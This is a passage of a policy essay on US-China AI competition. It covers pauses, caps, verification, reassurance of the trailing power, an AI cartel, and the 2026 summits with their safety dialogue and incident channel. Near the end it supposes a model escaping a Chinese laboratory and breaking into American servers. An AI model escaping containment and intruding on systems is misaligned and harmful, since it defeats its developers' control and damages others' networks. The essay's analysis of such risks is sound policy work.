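The cap gives China a strong reason to sign, but also a strong reason to cheat later. If inspectors need three months to find a hidden project, a China that cheated on a freeze would still be three months behind when they found it, and the United States would have time to respond. If China instead cheated on a cap after catching up, it would be three months ahead by the time inspectors found out. Inspections therefore have to get faster as the gap closes, when each side also has the most to hide.

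China has reason to worry about cheating too. An American project that stayed hidden for three months during a freeze would extend the lead from six months to nine, and China might then have no hope of catching up.

A real freeze would probably work partly like a cap. Even if both countries stopped training larger models, Chinese researchers could study published American methods, and Chinese companies could build more chip factories. An American president would therefore have reason to refuse any pause long enough to be useful.

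A short pause is easier to accept. After a three-month pause, the United States would still be three months ahead, and its developers would have had three months for safety work. It would also restart with more computing power, so it might recover part of the lead it had lost. But a second three-month pause would use up the rest of the lead, and both governments would know this when they negotiated the first.

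The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed over a similar problem, because each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, would have had to accept inspections and stop its own programme while the Americans were still armed with nuclear weapons. It proposed instead that the United States destroy its weapons first, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

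Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for AI companies to pace their work at the frontier has the same weakness from China's point of view. The tighter chip controls in his plan answer an American president's objection to a pause, but they do so by removing China's best reason to agree to one.

The earlier example of a moratorium suggested that a ban would suit the trailing side better than a pause that preserved the gap. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Scientists from both countries signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

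Neither appeal binds anyone. Amodei can slow Anthropic down, but he cannot make OpenAI or DeepSeek do the same. If American companies agreed to slow down together, they might break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, unless their government gave them permission. The statement's signatories have even less power over what governments do.

### What could reassure the side that is behind

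Researchers have proposed several ways to make a trailing power less afraid. Michael Mazarr, the RAND analyst who doubts that threats of sabotage would keep the peace, favours mutual restraint and reassurance. This approach addresses the fear behind the trust dilemma, which is that one state will hold back while its rival races ahead.

A trailing power could easily doubt such reassurance. A leader gives up nothing by promising not to build a system that it cannot yet build. The promise requires a sacrifice only once the system is within reach, and by then the trailing power has little time to respond if the leader breaks it. Restraint is more convincing when the leader gives something up earlier, for example by admitting foreign inspectors to its largest data centres or keeping a finished model off the market until both countries have tested it. OpenAI's pause in September was a smaller signal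 of this kind, but it was a company's decision, and the US government had promised nothing.

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, which would make the American AI industry more resilient, depends less on trust. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and then responding, instead of launching missiles at the first warning. Resilience would mainly reassure the United States, which could investigate an alarming report before acting if it did not fear losing everything in a first attack.

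The same logic could apply to a trailing power that expected its rival to reach superintelligence first. If its missiles, power grid and computer networks would survive whatever the rival did next, it would not have to win the race and could be more careful. China is already expanding its nuclear arsenal. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. A larger arsenal alarms Washington for other reasons, but it could make Beijing less desperate about AI.

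Resilience offers limited reassurance, for two reasons. Engineers can protect a power grid against known kinds of attack, but they cannot test it against weapons that only a superintelligence could design. One side's resilience can also frighten the other. If the United States protected its data centres so well that nobody could damage them, China would lose the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on to stop an American project, and it might conclude that it had to race.

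The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an AI cartel of states and firms. A business cartel restricts what its members produce, keeps competitors out and divides the profits. An AI cartel could similarly limit how fast its members advance and share the gains. A trailing power that joined would have less reason to fear being excluded from the benefits. Both leading states would also worry less about a third country overtaking them while they held back.

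The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way during the Cold War, while still building weapons against each other. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, they joined other suppliers in restricting exports of nuclear technology. Both gained from this because neither wanted more nuclear states. But the arrangement restrained outsiders much more than the two superpowers, whereas an AI cartel would have to restrain its own leading members.

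Cartels often fail because each member gains by secretly producing more than its share. The junior member might also suspect that the senior one would leave as soon as it could win alone. Joining would also mean China giving up much of its current strategy, because a cartel has to control who can use its product and Chinese companies compete by letting anyone download their models.

Catching cheats would be difficult too. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspections intrusive enough to expose cheating would then also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI fits this description. The same chips can train a model for hospitals or for hackers, and an inspector who could tell the difference might also learn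 how to copy the model. Counting large data centres would expose fewer secrets but provide weaker evidence that a state was complying.

A paper from February 2026 focuses on rivals' fear of being "trampled", which is broader than the fear of invasion. A country might keep its territory and nuclear weapons but find that decisions about trade, space or its own political system now depended on a much stronger state. Nuclear weapons do not remove this fear, because no government would use them over a lost export market.

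To persuade a trailing power to settle, the leader would have to promise convincingly that it would respect its rival's interests after winning. It could state in advance that it would not try to overthrow the rival's government. But nobody could enforce that promise after the race, and a promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would have the same problem. If the United States were ahead, Beijing would also have to trust future presidents, since American presidents change every four or eight years.

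Sharing medicines, safety methods or computing power during the race would reduce China's fear of being dominated but could not remove it, because China would most want to protect its independence after the race, and nobody can deliver that in advance.

### The summits of 2026

The American and Chinese presidents met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks could give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The prospect of that insight gives Washington a good reason to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little.

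China's commerce ministry said that Chinese and US officials held a first AI dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents.

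The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Its use does not mean that the two governments had agreed to negotiate over machines that far exceed human ability. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the same agreement without using the term.

Neither government has said much about how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, whose Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article EconoTimes cites,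 warned that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A working channel could prevent that mistake. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into American servers, Beijing could explain the break-in before Washington retaliated. But the warning would also reveal that China had a model capable of escaping, and that its developers had failed to contain it. A trailing power might not want its rival to know either fact.

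In September Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked for almost exactly that. He wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

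These positions are what we would expect given the asymmetry of a pause. The leader says it does not want rules because it is ahead, while the trailing side favours rules that might slow the leader. Xi may sincerely fear losing control of AI, but his words are weak evidence of it, because a Chinese leader who cared only about catching up could say the same things. His government has not offered to limit its own most advanced models in return.

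Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out a more practical agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. This would help a trailing power that had copied the leader's abilities without its safety methods, but it would not let either side check what the other was building.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi again called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Trump said afterwards that both leaders thought some minimum guardrails would be good but had not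 discussed which ones, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed global regulation of AI.

The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it limits only how armed forces use AI, so a state could honour it completely while racing to build superintelligence. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their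 lead.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has had a session since September. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, but accounts of it describe a conversation between the presidents, not a working session of officials. By China's count, then, there has been one session, held as part of trade talks.

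None of these commitments is a treaty, and neither country has accepted inspections or a limit on what its companies may train. The dialogue commits them only to talk. The incident channel could become a real obligation if the governments defined what counts as an incident and required each other to report one, but so far either side can stay silent without clearly breaking its word. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in September, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

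Export controls, by contrast, have legal force. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting left the chip dispute unresolved. From Beijing's perspective, the United States was offering talks about shared dangers while making it harder for China to stay close behind.

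A bargain is still possible. The United States could trade chips, because it can release them in stages and stop if China breaks the deal. China could offer access to its largest data centres in return. The presidents' next opportunity to bargain is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the subjects left for it are mostly tariffs and the trade truce.
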